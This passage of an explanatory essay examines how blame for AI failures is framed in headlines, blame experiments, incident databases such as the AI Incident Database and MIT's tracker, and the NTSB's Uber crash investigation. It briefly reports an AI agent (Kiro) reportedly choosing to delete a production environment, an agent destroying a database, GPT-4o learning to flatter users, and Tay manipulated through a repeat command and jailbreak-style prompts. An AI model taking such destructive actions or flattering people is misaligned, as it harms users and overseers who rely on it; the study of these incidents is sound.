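Headlines can't include everything, and they often leave out the company's decisions. Several headlines about Tay made people the subject: The Verge wrote that Twitter "taught" it, BuzzFeed News that the internet "turned" it, and The Washington Post that trolls "turned" it. Later headlines often made the software the subject. Michigan Public wrote that Grok had "started calling itself 'MechaHitler'", and Nolan's headline about the lost course materials described an AI agent destroying a database. Both kinds of headline can be accurate and still omit whoever wrote the instructions or granted the permissions.

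Verbs such as "says" can encourage readers to see a chatbot as an intentional speaker, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). Ryazanov and colleagues found that reporters almost always used such verbs for text produced by a language model. After ChatGPT's launch, the number of sentences that gave AI a human role, such as thinking or speaking, rose fivefold, but their share of all sentences about AI fell from 3.2% to 2.3% because AI coverage as a whole grew even faster.

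The share of sentences that presented AI as dangerous rose more clearly. Two people read a sample of 200 sentences about risk from each period. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two thirds of the later ones.

In 2016, a Tesla Model S in Autopilot mode failed to brake for a truck crossing its path, and the car's driver died. Tesla wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. This explanation attributes the same mistake to the software and the driver, and leaves out Tesla's own decisions, such as how long the car would let a driver ignore the road. American accident investigators later criticised that part of the design. They also blamed the truck driver for not giving way and the car's driver for relying too much on the automation.

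The sociologist Jack Stilgoe studied how people publicly described this crash, not its engineering. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), he wanted to know what people had learned from the crash and what they had ignored, a process he called "haphazard social learning". On this view, the first descriptions of a failure matter because regulators may build on them when deciding who is liable and what level of safety is enough.

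It is less certain that grammar changes readers' minds. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues gave Americans seven or eight pages of neutral articles about AI. Some participants read versions with human-like wording, such as how models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read about "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by how responsible each was for invented harms, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving the wrong opening hours.

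The wording made little or no difference to the rankings. Of the 815 people in the sample, 97 read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. The articles made them think worse of AI's effect on society but hardly changed how much responsibility they gave users or developers. Opinions about responsibility may therefore be fairly stable, at least over a single sitting.

That result weakens the case against human-like verbs, but it doesn't settle the question for news about failures. Hou and colleagues used articles that explained a technology, and both versions contained the same facts. With an accident, a reader may learn who did what only from the headline. If the headline omits the company, that omission probably misleads readers more than a human-like verb does.

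### Whether the press is biased against AI companies

Companies sometimes suspect that reporters favour the most damaging explanation. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used two language models to identify the moral and tone of 12,924 English-language articles published in North America, China, India and the Middle East between January 2022 and September 2024. The share of cautionary stories about AI was about 15 percentage points higher in North American outlets than in outlets elsewhere.

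Most of that gap reflects a general habit of negative reporting. In Piper and Pearman's fitted model, North American articles about AI had a 33% chance of a negative tone, compared with 41% for articles from the same outlets that were mainly about something else. After they adjusted for tone, the gap in cautionary stories shrank to 5 percentage points. These results are weak evidence of a special hostility to AI. They also don't show that reporters pick the right cause when an AI system fails, because the study did not examine reports of failures separately.

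News coverage of Tay blamed Twitter users far more often than Microsoft, which shows that the press is not always hostile to companies. Coverage of Amazon was closer to the hostile treatment that companies fear. Reporters could not see inside the system in either case.

### How people divide the blame

Experiments can avoid that difficulty by telling everyone exactly what happened. Carro and Lagnado gave participants in Britain and the United States a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. They varied how much of the plan came from the user, and asked people to rate the user and the AI separately on scales from 0 to 100:

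| What the user asked for | User as cause | AI as cause | Blame for user | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money, by hacking bank accounts | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Money, with no method given | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| Neither, because the AI chose its own goal | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

People blamed the user for a crime he had ordered, but they blamed the AI when it had devised the crime itself. The people who asked Grok to undress a classmate resemble the user who ordered the crime. The Kiro outage is closer to the case in which the AI devised it, if the Financial Times's sources are right that an engineer set the task and Kiro decided to delete the environment. That may help explain why so few commentators accepted "user error" as the cause.

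The AI did the hacking in every version, so its place in the chain of events cannot explain the change. Autonomy seems a better explanation. Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI told a person to make money and the person decided to hack banks. Participants then rated the person above 90 as a cause and the AI below 30.

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, got a somewhat different result from three studies with 628 people. Participants blamed whichever party had broken a norm, whether it was a person or a machine, and blaming one more meant blaming the other less. Both teams' results suggest that people consider who departed from what they were supposed to do, but the results differ on whether people are more lenient toward machines.

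Carro and Lagnado's first stories left out the developer, as early news reports often do. They added one in a later experiment with 160 people. In some versions, the developer had released the AI after its own tests showed that the AI could attack banks. In others, the developer had skipped the tests. Participants rated the developer about as highly as the user who had ordered the hacking, or as the AI that had chosen it. They also rated the user lower than earlier participants had, especially when he had asked only for money, but the AI's ratings hardly changed.

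The public can notice a design choice if somebody describes it plainly, but people usually learn about such choices late. The Canadian commissioner's findings about xAI's risk assessment, for example, came out five months after X blamed users.

How closely a user was involved in the events also affects how much people blame them. *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, 2024) compared harm by human drivers and soldiers with identical harm by autonomous cars and robot soldiers. People blamed those who did the driving or fighting more than those who had handed the job to a machine. When the human was less involved, or did not know about the programming that led to the harm, blame shifted to the manufacturer and the technology company's executives. This happened both when participants rated each party separately and when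 they divided a fixed total of blame. A company therefore has a reason to describe the user as the person in control.

### Where the AI's share goes

A court cannot fine a chatbot, so any blame that people assign to the AI must shift to another party or disappear. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors. Each judged two of four invented accidents, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. The jurors first divided the fault between the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. They then divided it again without the AI, after the researchers told them that an AI is not a legal person.

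About 36% of the jurors blamed the AI in at least one accident. The law generally assigns an employee's negligence to the employer, but not all of these jurors passed the AI's share to the company that deployed it once the AI could no longer be blamed. Two of them had given the victim 10% of the blame, the deployer 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. One then raised the deployer's share to 55%. The other cut the deployer's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%.

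Some of the AI's blame went to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 judgments (73%) that had blamed the AI. That measure is generous because it includes jurors who scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. A stricter measure, which counts only judgments where the victim's or user's share rose more than proportionally, gives 27%. Even the lower figure would matter to victims, because their compensation usually falls as their share of the fault rises.

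Nguyen and colleagues compare this leakage to the "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for how the nearest human operator takes the blame when an automated system fails. The engineer in the Kiro outage was in that position. One juror in the data-loss case instead gave the AI 65% of the fault because it had deleted the data "without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame the deployer separately.

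Jurors who blamed the AI did not necessarily think of it as a person. Blaming the AI was barely correlated with believing that everyday AI systems can plan or control themselves (0.12) or feel pain or pleasure (0.11). This fits Hou and colleagues' finding that human-like language has little immediate effect on who people hold responsible.

Blame can also shrink when several companies are involved. In *Ambiguous Actorhood*, Knight and Goldstein (2026) studied reactions to wrongdoing by organisations with more or less complicated structures. People blamed the core company less when it had subsidiaries, suppliers or joint ventures, and they did not shift that blame to the other parts. The study was not about AI, but AI products often involve several firms. When the furniture shop and its AI supplier blame each other, both may receive less blame than they deserve.

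### Scapegoat or symptom

Many scholars treat blaming an AI system as scapegoating, because people who are angry at the algorithm do not ask about the executives and engineers who chose to use it. Nguyen and colleagues' results give this worry some support, since people did not extend much of their blame for the AI to the deployer.

In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) agree that an AI system cannot be morally responsible and that companies may hide behind it. But they think it is a mistake to dismiss the public's reaction as irrational. They argue that people blame AI because it really is opaque and unpredictable, and that people's complaints contain information about what went wrong. They also argue that the scapegoating theory gives institutions little guidance on how to respond.

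They sort such complaints into three types. "Ignorance" means that people do not understand how the system reached its result, which suggests a failure of transparency. "Diminished control" means that somebody felt overruled or unable to intervene, which suggests that the organisation divided authority badly between people and software. "Condemnation" means that the outcome crossed a moral boundary, which calls for a review of the system's rules as well as a technical repair.

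Killoran and Park's main example is a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth. Families allege that an algorithm called nH Predict denied care that doctors had approved, and that the company kept using it despite knowing that it had a 90% error rate. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every decision. A family who complains that a machine overruled their doctor is complaining about diminished control, and an investigator can examine that complaint by checking how often the reviewers departed from the algorithm's recommendation.

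Killoran and Park's idea works less well for finding a technical cause. Neither pity for Tay nor fear of it would have led an engineer to the "repeat after me" command. Anger about Grok's images showed that a boundary had been crossed, but not whether the fault lay in the filter, the new button or the model. Killoran and Park offer an argument but do not test whether their types predict the faults that investigators later find.

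Their proposal also depends on somebody tracing the complaint to the people responsible. The mock jurors did not do this reliably when the researchers took the AI away. A regulator or safety team could do it more systematically by treating each complaint as a reason to look for the decision behind the software's behaviour. A company that sees complaints only as bad publicity is more likely to revise its public statement than to change the product.

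## How incident databases record causes

Company statements and news reports about an AI failure often end up in an incident database, where an editor or a language model reduces them to a short record with a few labels. Researchers then count the labels and report, for instance, that about half of AI incidents are intentional. The databases are good for finding similar cases but much less reliable about causes, because the labels are usually based on little beyond press coverage.

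### Who enters the records

The AI Incident Database opened in November 2020. Its founders modeled it on aviation's shared accident records, which many people credit with making flying safer. Anyone can submit a published report through a web form, and editors review each submission. When Richards and colleagues downloaded the database in March 2025, it held 962 incidents based on 4,743 reports. Most submitters had sent one report, while a handful had sent hundreds, and the most prolific were current or former editors.

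The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is "implicated". An implicated system need not have caused the harm or near harm. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), co-written by several of the database's editors, gives Uber's self-driving cars running red lights as an example of a near harm.

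The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also accepts submissions from the public and relies mainly on news and trade media. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the repository's definition, under which an incident must be sudden, become public, take the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and cause or potentially cause harm. This definition excludes failures that companies keep quiet.

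The OECD's monitor uses software to sort news articles and group those about the same event. It counts an event as an incident if an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm, such as an injury, a violation of rights or the disruption of critical infrastructure. An event that could have led to harm but did not is a "hazard". When articles about the same event support different classifications, the monitor uses the most common one, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A language model then writes the title and summary and fills in details such as the severity of the harm.

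MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes all its reports from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to label each incident by cause, type of harm and severity.

The OECD's automated method produces far more records than the editors do. *Whose Risks Count?* combined the three collections, removed duplicates and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Of these, 2,872 came from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC together, and the other 6,129 came only from the OECD.

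Whether a database records a failure can depend on the facts in dispute. The Kiro outage clearly fits AIAAIC's definition because it was a disruption that became public. It fits the OECD's definition less well because a tool that shows customers their spending is hard to classify as critical infrastructure. If Amazon is right that no customer asked about the outage, an editor at the AI Incident Database might also struggle to identify a harm.

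### Four schemes for recording a cause

*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), a scheme for finding the technical causes of incidents. An annotator first records what the system was for, which news reports nearly always mention. The annotator then uses earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal, along with expert knowledge, to infer how this system probably worked and what probably went wrong. One possible cause is "concept drift", in which the world changes until what a model learned no longer fits it.

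Each GMF label comes with a passage from a report, the annotator's reasoning and a confidence rating of "known" or "potential". In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were "potential". The scheme allows several technical causes per incident, and annotators gave an average of nearly four.

MIT's causal taxonomy classifies incidents by which entity the reports present as the main cause (AI, human or other), whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the problem arose before or after deployment. According to the AI Incident Database, which also hosts the taxonomy, "human" covers choosing poor training data, designing a system for malicious ends and using one improperly, so a developer's careless mistake and a user's deliberate misuse would both be labelled "human".

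Hoffmann developed a third scheme at CSET, the Georgetown research centre. It has six "mechanisms" of harm, three intentional and three unintentional. The intentional ones are harm by design, in which the developer builds a system to do harm; misuse, in which only the user means harm; and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight and "integration harm", in which a system works as intended and nobody attacks or misuses it, but it causes harm in the setting where it is deployed.

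The OECD has also published criteria for reporting incidents, separate from its news monitor. According to Sidhu and colleagues, these cover whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and include categories such as human error, intentional misuse and overreliance. Reports can also describe failures in the data, the model and the wider system. The criteria suit someone with inside knowledge better than someone working from newspaper articles.

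Applying the definitions to Tay and Kiro gives these results:

| Scheme | Tay | Kiro outage |
|---|---|---|
| GMF | Known: a command that repeated users' words. Potential: faulty learning, weak filters | Known: overly broad permissions. Potential: the agent's choice to delete |
| MIT | Human and intentional, or AI and unintentional; after deployment | Human or AI; unintentional; after deployment |
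| CSET mechanisms | Misuse or attack for the dictated posts, AI failure for the others | AI failure with a failure of oversight, or integration harm |
| OECD criteria | Intentional misuse, with a failure in the wider system | Human error, perhaps overreliance; AI as direct cause or contributing factor |

For the Kiro incident, the label mostly depends on whose account the database editor believes. In the MIT scheme, Amazon's account leads to "human" and that of the Financial Times's sources leads to "AI", so choosing either label means taking a side in the dispute.

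GMF avoids that choice, but it gives the firmest labels to causes that a company is willing to admit. Amazon admitted that the permissions were too broad, so an annotator can mark them as "known". A careful annotator would sensibly mark the deletion as only "potential", because the claim rests on anonymous sources.

Tay's dictated posts are hard to classify under the CSET mechanisms. Hoffmann describes antisemitic groups who labelled pictures of portable ovens "Jewish baby stroller", so Google's image search showed the pictures to anyone who searched for that phrase. She counts this as misuse because the search matched words to pictures as it normally does. Tay's repeat command arguably worked normally too. But Hoffmann also counts prompts that get a chatbot to break its maker's rules as attacks, and that description fits Tay's posts about as well.

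Either label leaves Microsoft's missing safeguard out of the record, because integration harm applies only when nobody attacked or misused the system. A coder could add "AI failure", but that describes how the system behaved rather than what the company neglected. Similarly, a coder would probably classify the use of Grok's image editor to undress people in photographs as misuse, and no mechanism would record that xAI had released the tool without a proper assessment.

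### The published codings of Tay

An early CSET scheme used in the AI Incident Database had three categories of failure: specification (the system did not do what its designers wanted), robustness (it could not cope with its surroundings or input) and assurance (nobody could adequately monitor or control it). The coders assigned Tay to all three, which is defensible but gives an engineer little indication of where to start.

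The same coders rated Tay's autonomy as "medium", which the scheme defines as a human overseeing the system's actions. That rating is hard to reconcile with Tay's rate of about 100 posts a minute.

The MIT labels for Tay differ between the English and Japanese versions of its incident page. A copy of the English page gives the main cause as AI and the outcome as unintentional, while a copy of the Japanese page, AI Incident Database's *インシデント 6*, gives the cause as human and the outcome as intentional. Both pages list 28 reports and mark the labels as machine-classified, so the labels probably come from different runs of the software. Either classification is plausible, but a researcher counting malicious incidents would include or exclude Tay depending on which page they used. Neither page combines "human" with "unintentional", the labels that would point to carelessness at Microsoft.

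The record also names "Microsoft and Taybot" as the system's developers and deployers, which lists the chatbot as one of its own developers. It includes GMF among the schemes applied to Tay but does not show the GMF labels.

NIST's slide deck *AI Incident Database* separates accidents, misuse and security incidents (those in which the AI system is the target). It lists Tay as a security incident, which matches Peter Lee's description of an attack, though the early CSET coding of the incident recorded every kind of fault that it had a category for.

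The "deployer" field in the AI Incident Database can mislead. *Whose Risks Count?* points out that, in one case, the database lists the hackers who exploited Meta's AI system as deployers alongside Meta. A count of deployers' mistakes based on that field would therefore include some attackers.

### Two hundred random incidents

Hoffmann derived her mechanisms from an earlier, non-random set of more than 200 incidents. To check that they still fitted, she coded a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database. AI failure contributed to 89 of them, more than any other mechanism. In 48, she could not tell whether a developer had built the system for harm or a user had misused an ordinary one. An incident could have more than one label, so the totals do not add up to 200.

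With a sample of this size, the true share of AI failures in the database could be from about 38% to 51%. The category is also very broad, covering errors, malfunctions, declining performance and biased output. One of Hoffmann's examples is a program in Arkansas that miscalculated how many hours of home care disabled people should receive, because it handled conditions such as diabetes wrongly. That was a fault in the software, but not necessarily in anything a model had learned, so the 89 cases should not all be counted as model defects.

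The 48 undecided cases often depend on a fact that outsiders cannot see. For example, the maker of an app that produces fake nude pictures may have trained a model for that purpose or used someone else's general image model. The harm is intentional either way, but in the second case only the user intends it, not the developer. In nearly a quarter of the sample, it is therefore unclear who intended the harm, which is what a regulator deciding whom to pursue most needs to know.

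Hoffmann concludes that most incidents are unintentional, but she counted a harm as unintentional whenever she could not tell whether the company had intended it or failed to prevent it. This assumption is fair to companies, since carelessness is more common than malice, but it groups companies that ignored an obvious danger with those that had an unforeseeable accident. She does not report how many cases the assumption affected, or how often a second coder would have agreed with her.

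MIT's language model tagged about half of all incidents in the same database as intentional, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident Overview*. Part of the difference from Hoffmann's results may come from newer cases, because the intentional share has been rising and image, voice and video generators now account for about half of reported incidents. The methods also differ, because Hoffmann could record both an attack and a failure for one incident, while MIT's scheme allows only one answer on intent.

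### What companies add to the record

Since 2023 the editors of the AI Incident Database have tagged reports that contain a response from a company involved. They define a response as a public, official statement from an organisation allegedly responsible for the system. They hoped developers and deployers would supply the technical details missing from press coverage.

Richards and colleagues found 163 tagged responses, attached to 48 of the 962 incidents. They read the responses and found that only five met the definition, so they report that 97% did not. In one place they give the total as 64, but that would make the share 92%, so 163 must be right.

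The 97% reflects how reports were tagged more than whether companies answered their critics. Editors had begun to tag reactions from victims, parents and lawmakers as responses. One incident, about fake nude pictures of pupils at a New Jersey school, had 21 of these. Other tagged reports quoted a company answering a journalist's question, often by blaming somebody else. The publisher of *Sports Illustrated* blamed a supplier for articles by apparently invented authors, and the developer of a faulty sepsis-prediction tool said that hospitals could adjust it to their own practice.

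The five official responses included Lee's apology for Tay and an incident report about a security robot that had collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. Richards and colleagues found that even the official statements contained almost nothing about what the companies had learned, and that no company seemed to have submitted its response directly.

They also argue that knowing who is responsible does not make a response more likely. A single organisation had developed and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with responses. The difference is five or six incidents, so it could easily be due to chance. The lack of detail is a bigger problem for anyone studying causes, because it leaves the database with a company's explanation mainly as reporters chose to quote it.

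### Which way the labels lean

News outlets prefer events that are surprising or fit a current debate. Hoffmann thinks this makes the database overstate misuse and understate integration harm, which is usually less spectacular. For example, a scheduling program that gives Starbucks workers unpredictable hours is less striking than a fake video of a celebrity.

Press coverage probably also misses many attacks. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, published in 2026, compares security experts' ranking of the main risks of language models with a ranking based on incidents. The experts ranked prompt injection first and misinformation thirteenth, while in the incident data prompt injection was twelfth and misinformation second. Agreement between the rankings was 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true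 agreement might be no better than chance. The experts may worry too much about prompt injection, but the incident data may also undercount it, because anyone can notice a chatbot's false answer, while an attack like EchoLeak can leave its victim with nothing to report.

Almost all the reports in the AI Incident Database are in English. This surely favours incidents in English-speaking countries, but its effect on the causes recorded is harder to predict. Piper and Pearman found that North American outlets tell more cautionary stories about AI than outlets elsewhere, which might bias the records slightly against companies. A failure that only local papers covered may also reach the database through a short English summary that leaves out what local investigators found.

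Reporters can rarely look inside a system, so the causes they label will lean towards users and visible behaviour, and away from faults inside the product. Richards and colleagues mention an exception, the crash in which a self-driving car first killed a pedestrian. Official investigators published their findings, which allowed a researcher to identify 24 sources of risk, some of them organisational and cultural.

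Schemes that allow only one main cause make this worse. The MIT scheme records the entity that reports "present" as the main cause, so its labels partly reflect how reporters told the story. If people tend to notice a deliberate wrongdoer first, as the experiments on blame suggest, the label will often go to the user. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (Hadan, Hadi Mogavi and colleagues, 2025) used a scheme that includes organisations' decisions, and found widespread harm from poor decisions in 202 incidents involving privacy and ethics. The choice of topics may explain part of that result, but the scheme also matters, because coders can hardly record a cause that their form leaves out.

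MIT asks whether each incident arose before or after deployment, and this way of sorting incidents hides faults in training. Its software classified almost all incidents as arising after deployment and only 2% as arising before. Yet the AI Incident Database gives a model weakness caused by coding errors as an example of a problem that arises before deployment. GPT-4o learned to flatter people in training, before OpenAI released the update, and the harm began afterwards. A classification based on when people were hurt will label nearly everything "post-deployment", including many model defects.

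Rules for doubtful cases bias the labels in other ways. Hoffmann's default favours accident over intent. The OECD's majority rule favours whichever version most outlets repeat, so ten articles based on one agency report could outweigh one by a local reporter who checked the facts. GMF's use of earlier incidents favours diagnoses that annotators have already made, so a wrong one could be repeated in similar cases.

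These effects also make trends hard to interpret. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident Timeline* reports that the share of incidents attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. The share may have fallen because AI systems became more reliable, because such failures increased more slowly than deepfakes and scams, or because reporters lost interest in ordinary mistakes.

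### How far coders agree

A count of causes is unreliable if careful people choose different causes after reading the same reports. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children, 150 of which two coders labelled independently. Their agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed, where it fell below the usual threshold of 0.80. The paper therefore treats every finding that depends on the failure labels as provisional.

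That pattern makes sense because a news story usually describes the injury but leaves the reader to work out the fault. It may not hold everywhere. In a smaller test for *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three coders tagged five incidents and disagreed most about harm, because two of them knew less about the subject than the third. Their tags overlapped by 0.71 on average, where 1 would mean identical sets. ChatGPT's overlap with the human coders was about 0.55.

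Newer language models do much better at classifying incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two people with backgrounds in AI research classified ten incidents, then discussed their differences until they agreed on labels. The researchers tested eight models against these labels. On the causal questions, every model matched the agreed labels more often than the two people had originally matched each other.

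This test was easier than it looks. Two people who each make a few mistakes will usually match the right answer more often than they match each other, so a model can score higher than their rate of agreement without being more accurate than either of them. One of the three causal questions asked about timing, and the answer to that is nearly always "post-deployment". The test also covered only ten incidents, which the MIT team acknowledges is very few.

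The reviewers also had to rely on the incident reports alone and ignore anything else they knew. This is a fair test of how well a model reads the reports, but a model could get a perfect score and still repeat a company's false explanation. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, which introduced the tracker, advised readers to treat the tracker's trends as illustrative until they were validated further.

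*Whose Risks Count?* reports a larger check of its coding, in which one language model agreed closely with a human coder on 100 incidents, scoring 0.92. Agreement between that model and a second one was 0.86 to 0.92 on who had provided the AI system, but 0.66 to 0.84 on who had deployed it. The deployer seems to be harder to identify, which is a problem for disputes about deployment decisions. Both models were versions of Anthropic's Claude, so they may share mistakes that comparing them would not reveal.

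### Several taxonomies side by side

The editors of the AI Incident Database have never claimed to settle what caused an incident. *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* (AI Incident Database, 2021) states that the database "does not offer one canonical source of truth". It argues that reasonable people will classify the same event differently, so the database should collect reports from many outlets and host several taxonomies.

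Sidhu and colleagues defend this approach. Inconsistent definitions of an incident cause trouble, because a legal definition determines what a company must report. But different taxonomies can coexist, since one may classify failures by cause and another by harm. An engineer looking for faults in translation software and a lawmaker studying injuries to children do not need the same labels.

Paeth and colleagues reply more directly to the complaint about causes. They accept that it may be impossible to know whether a harm would have happened without the AI system, because the question concerns events that never took place. Even developers may lack the necessary logs. They point out that people report incidents in aviation and computer security despite similar uncertainty. They also admit that refining the definitions, examples and annotation procedures reduced disagreement between annotators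 but did not remove it, and that GMF fits poorly when someone uses a working system to cause harm.

The comparison with aviation is limited because air accident investigators can examine the wreckage and the flight recorder, while AI database editors usually have to work from articles. But the editors are right that an uncertain record is better than none, provided it shows how uncertain it is. GMF's "potential" label makes the uncertainty clear, which MIT's single answer for the main cause does badly.

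Hosting several taxonomies helps only if somebody applies them. In 2024, 214 of the database's more than 750 incidents had labels from CSET's harm taxonomy, and 188 had GMF labels. Krawczyk and colleagues found in 2026 that most reports carried only basic information. MIT's software has since labelled the whole database, so the easiest labels to count are from MIT's scheme, which has the least room for recording several causes.

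Differences between classification schemes don't explain every disagreement. CSET and MIT may describe Tay differently because they ask different questions, but the two MIT codings of Tay give opposite answers to the same questions. Either at least one coding misrepresents what the reports present as the main cause, or the reports disagree about the cause and no single answer is correct.

Recording whose account each label follows would help in disputed cases. Each GMF label already comes with a passage and a reason, so this would take little extra work. For the Kiro outage, an editor could enter both "human error", citing Amazon's rebuttal, and "AI failure", citing the Financial Times's report. If Amazon ever published its post-mortem, the editor could correct whichever label turned out to be wrong.

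## What an investigator must be able to see

The people who investigated a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, had much more to work with than the news articles most database editors rely on. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a main road away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to take over if the software failed, was in the driver's seat.

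The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber gave the agency the car's sensor data and video from inside it. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own recorders, so investigators could check Uber's figures for the car's speed and movement against Volvo's data.

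### The last six seconds

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph, but it never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Predicted that it would stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Predicted that it would stay still |
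| 3.9 | Vehicle | Predicted that it would continue along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Switched between those two predictions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicted that it would stay still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Predicted that it would continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognised an emergency and held back the brakes |
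| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown |

The software used an object's earlier positions to predict where it was going, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. As a result, it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily towards the car's lane as a new object. Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although it trained its operators to watch for them.

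Uber's engineers had added a one-second delay before emergency braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision. By then it was too late to prevent one, so the software did not brake hard even to soften the impact.

Volvo's emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, the braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, although Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

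Vasquez told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the tablet on which operators logged events, but the tablet's data showed no such use. Video showed her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. Records from a streaming service showed that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip.

Her lawyers later said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. The camera did not show the place where she had put that phone, so the video alone can't show which screen she was watching.

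One of the recordings, a video from the front of the car, was misleading. Herzberg becomes visible in it only about two seconds before the impact, which makes it look as if nobody could have seen her sooner. Four days later, police drove the same car along the road at night, and an officer could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away. At the speed of the crash, the car would have covered that distance in about ten seconds.

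### The Board's finding and the prosecution

The investigators also examined how Uber ran its tests. Its self-driving division had no safety department and no manager dedicated to assessing risks. In autumn 2017 it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. In the months around that change, occasional video checks caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. But investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash.

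Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB blamed her long distraction on "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It concluded that Uber had not done enough to counter this tendency.

The Board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the "probable cause". It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address their complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

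The probable cause and contributing factors omit the discarded positions and the delayed braking, which appear elsewhere in the report as risks Uber should have managed. So even investigators with excellent records select among causes. The Board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more emphasis on the company. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) quotes him calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first.

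Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so another county's attorney, Sheila Polk, decided whether to charge the company. In a March letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but gave no reasons. Her decision came eight months before the Board adopted its report.

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* recounts that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and that prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had left her alone in the car, according to NHPR.

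These outcomes are consistent. The court had to decide what Vasquez was guilty of, whereas the NTSB investigates to prevent further accidents and does not assign blame. Its six recommendations went to Uber, Arizona, the federal road safety agency and an association of state officials. Uber put a second person back in each car, began monitoring operators' attention in real time, removed the braking delay and left Volvo's emergency braking on. Someone who knew only the criminal case would know that the operator was distracted but have little idea why those changes mattered.

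### Which records can test which cause

Outsiders rarely get such a complete record from AI chatbots and agents. Ezell and colleagues draw on accident research to propose a framework for investigating agents. It sorts possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how a developer built the agent, including its training, its system prompt and the code that connects the model to tools and filters. Contextual factors come from a particular task, such as vague instructions, a broken tool or a malicious email.

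Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in what the agent notices, understands, decides or does. The label does not imply that the agent thinks like a person. These errors come last in the chain of causes, so finding one doesn't end an investigation. Uber's software detected Herzberg in time but never classified her correctly, which would count as an error of understanding. The software also kept discarding her earlier positions, a system factor that made the error worse.

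Ezell and colleagues then match each group with the records needed to test it. System prompts and change logs help with system factors, for example, while the user's prompts and the material an agent read help with contextual ones. Applied to the earlier disputes, their list gives an investigator plenty to ask for:

| Record | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| System prompts and change logs | What the unauthorised instruction told Grok about South Africa |
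| Users' prompts | How many people disguised their requests for sexualised images |
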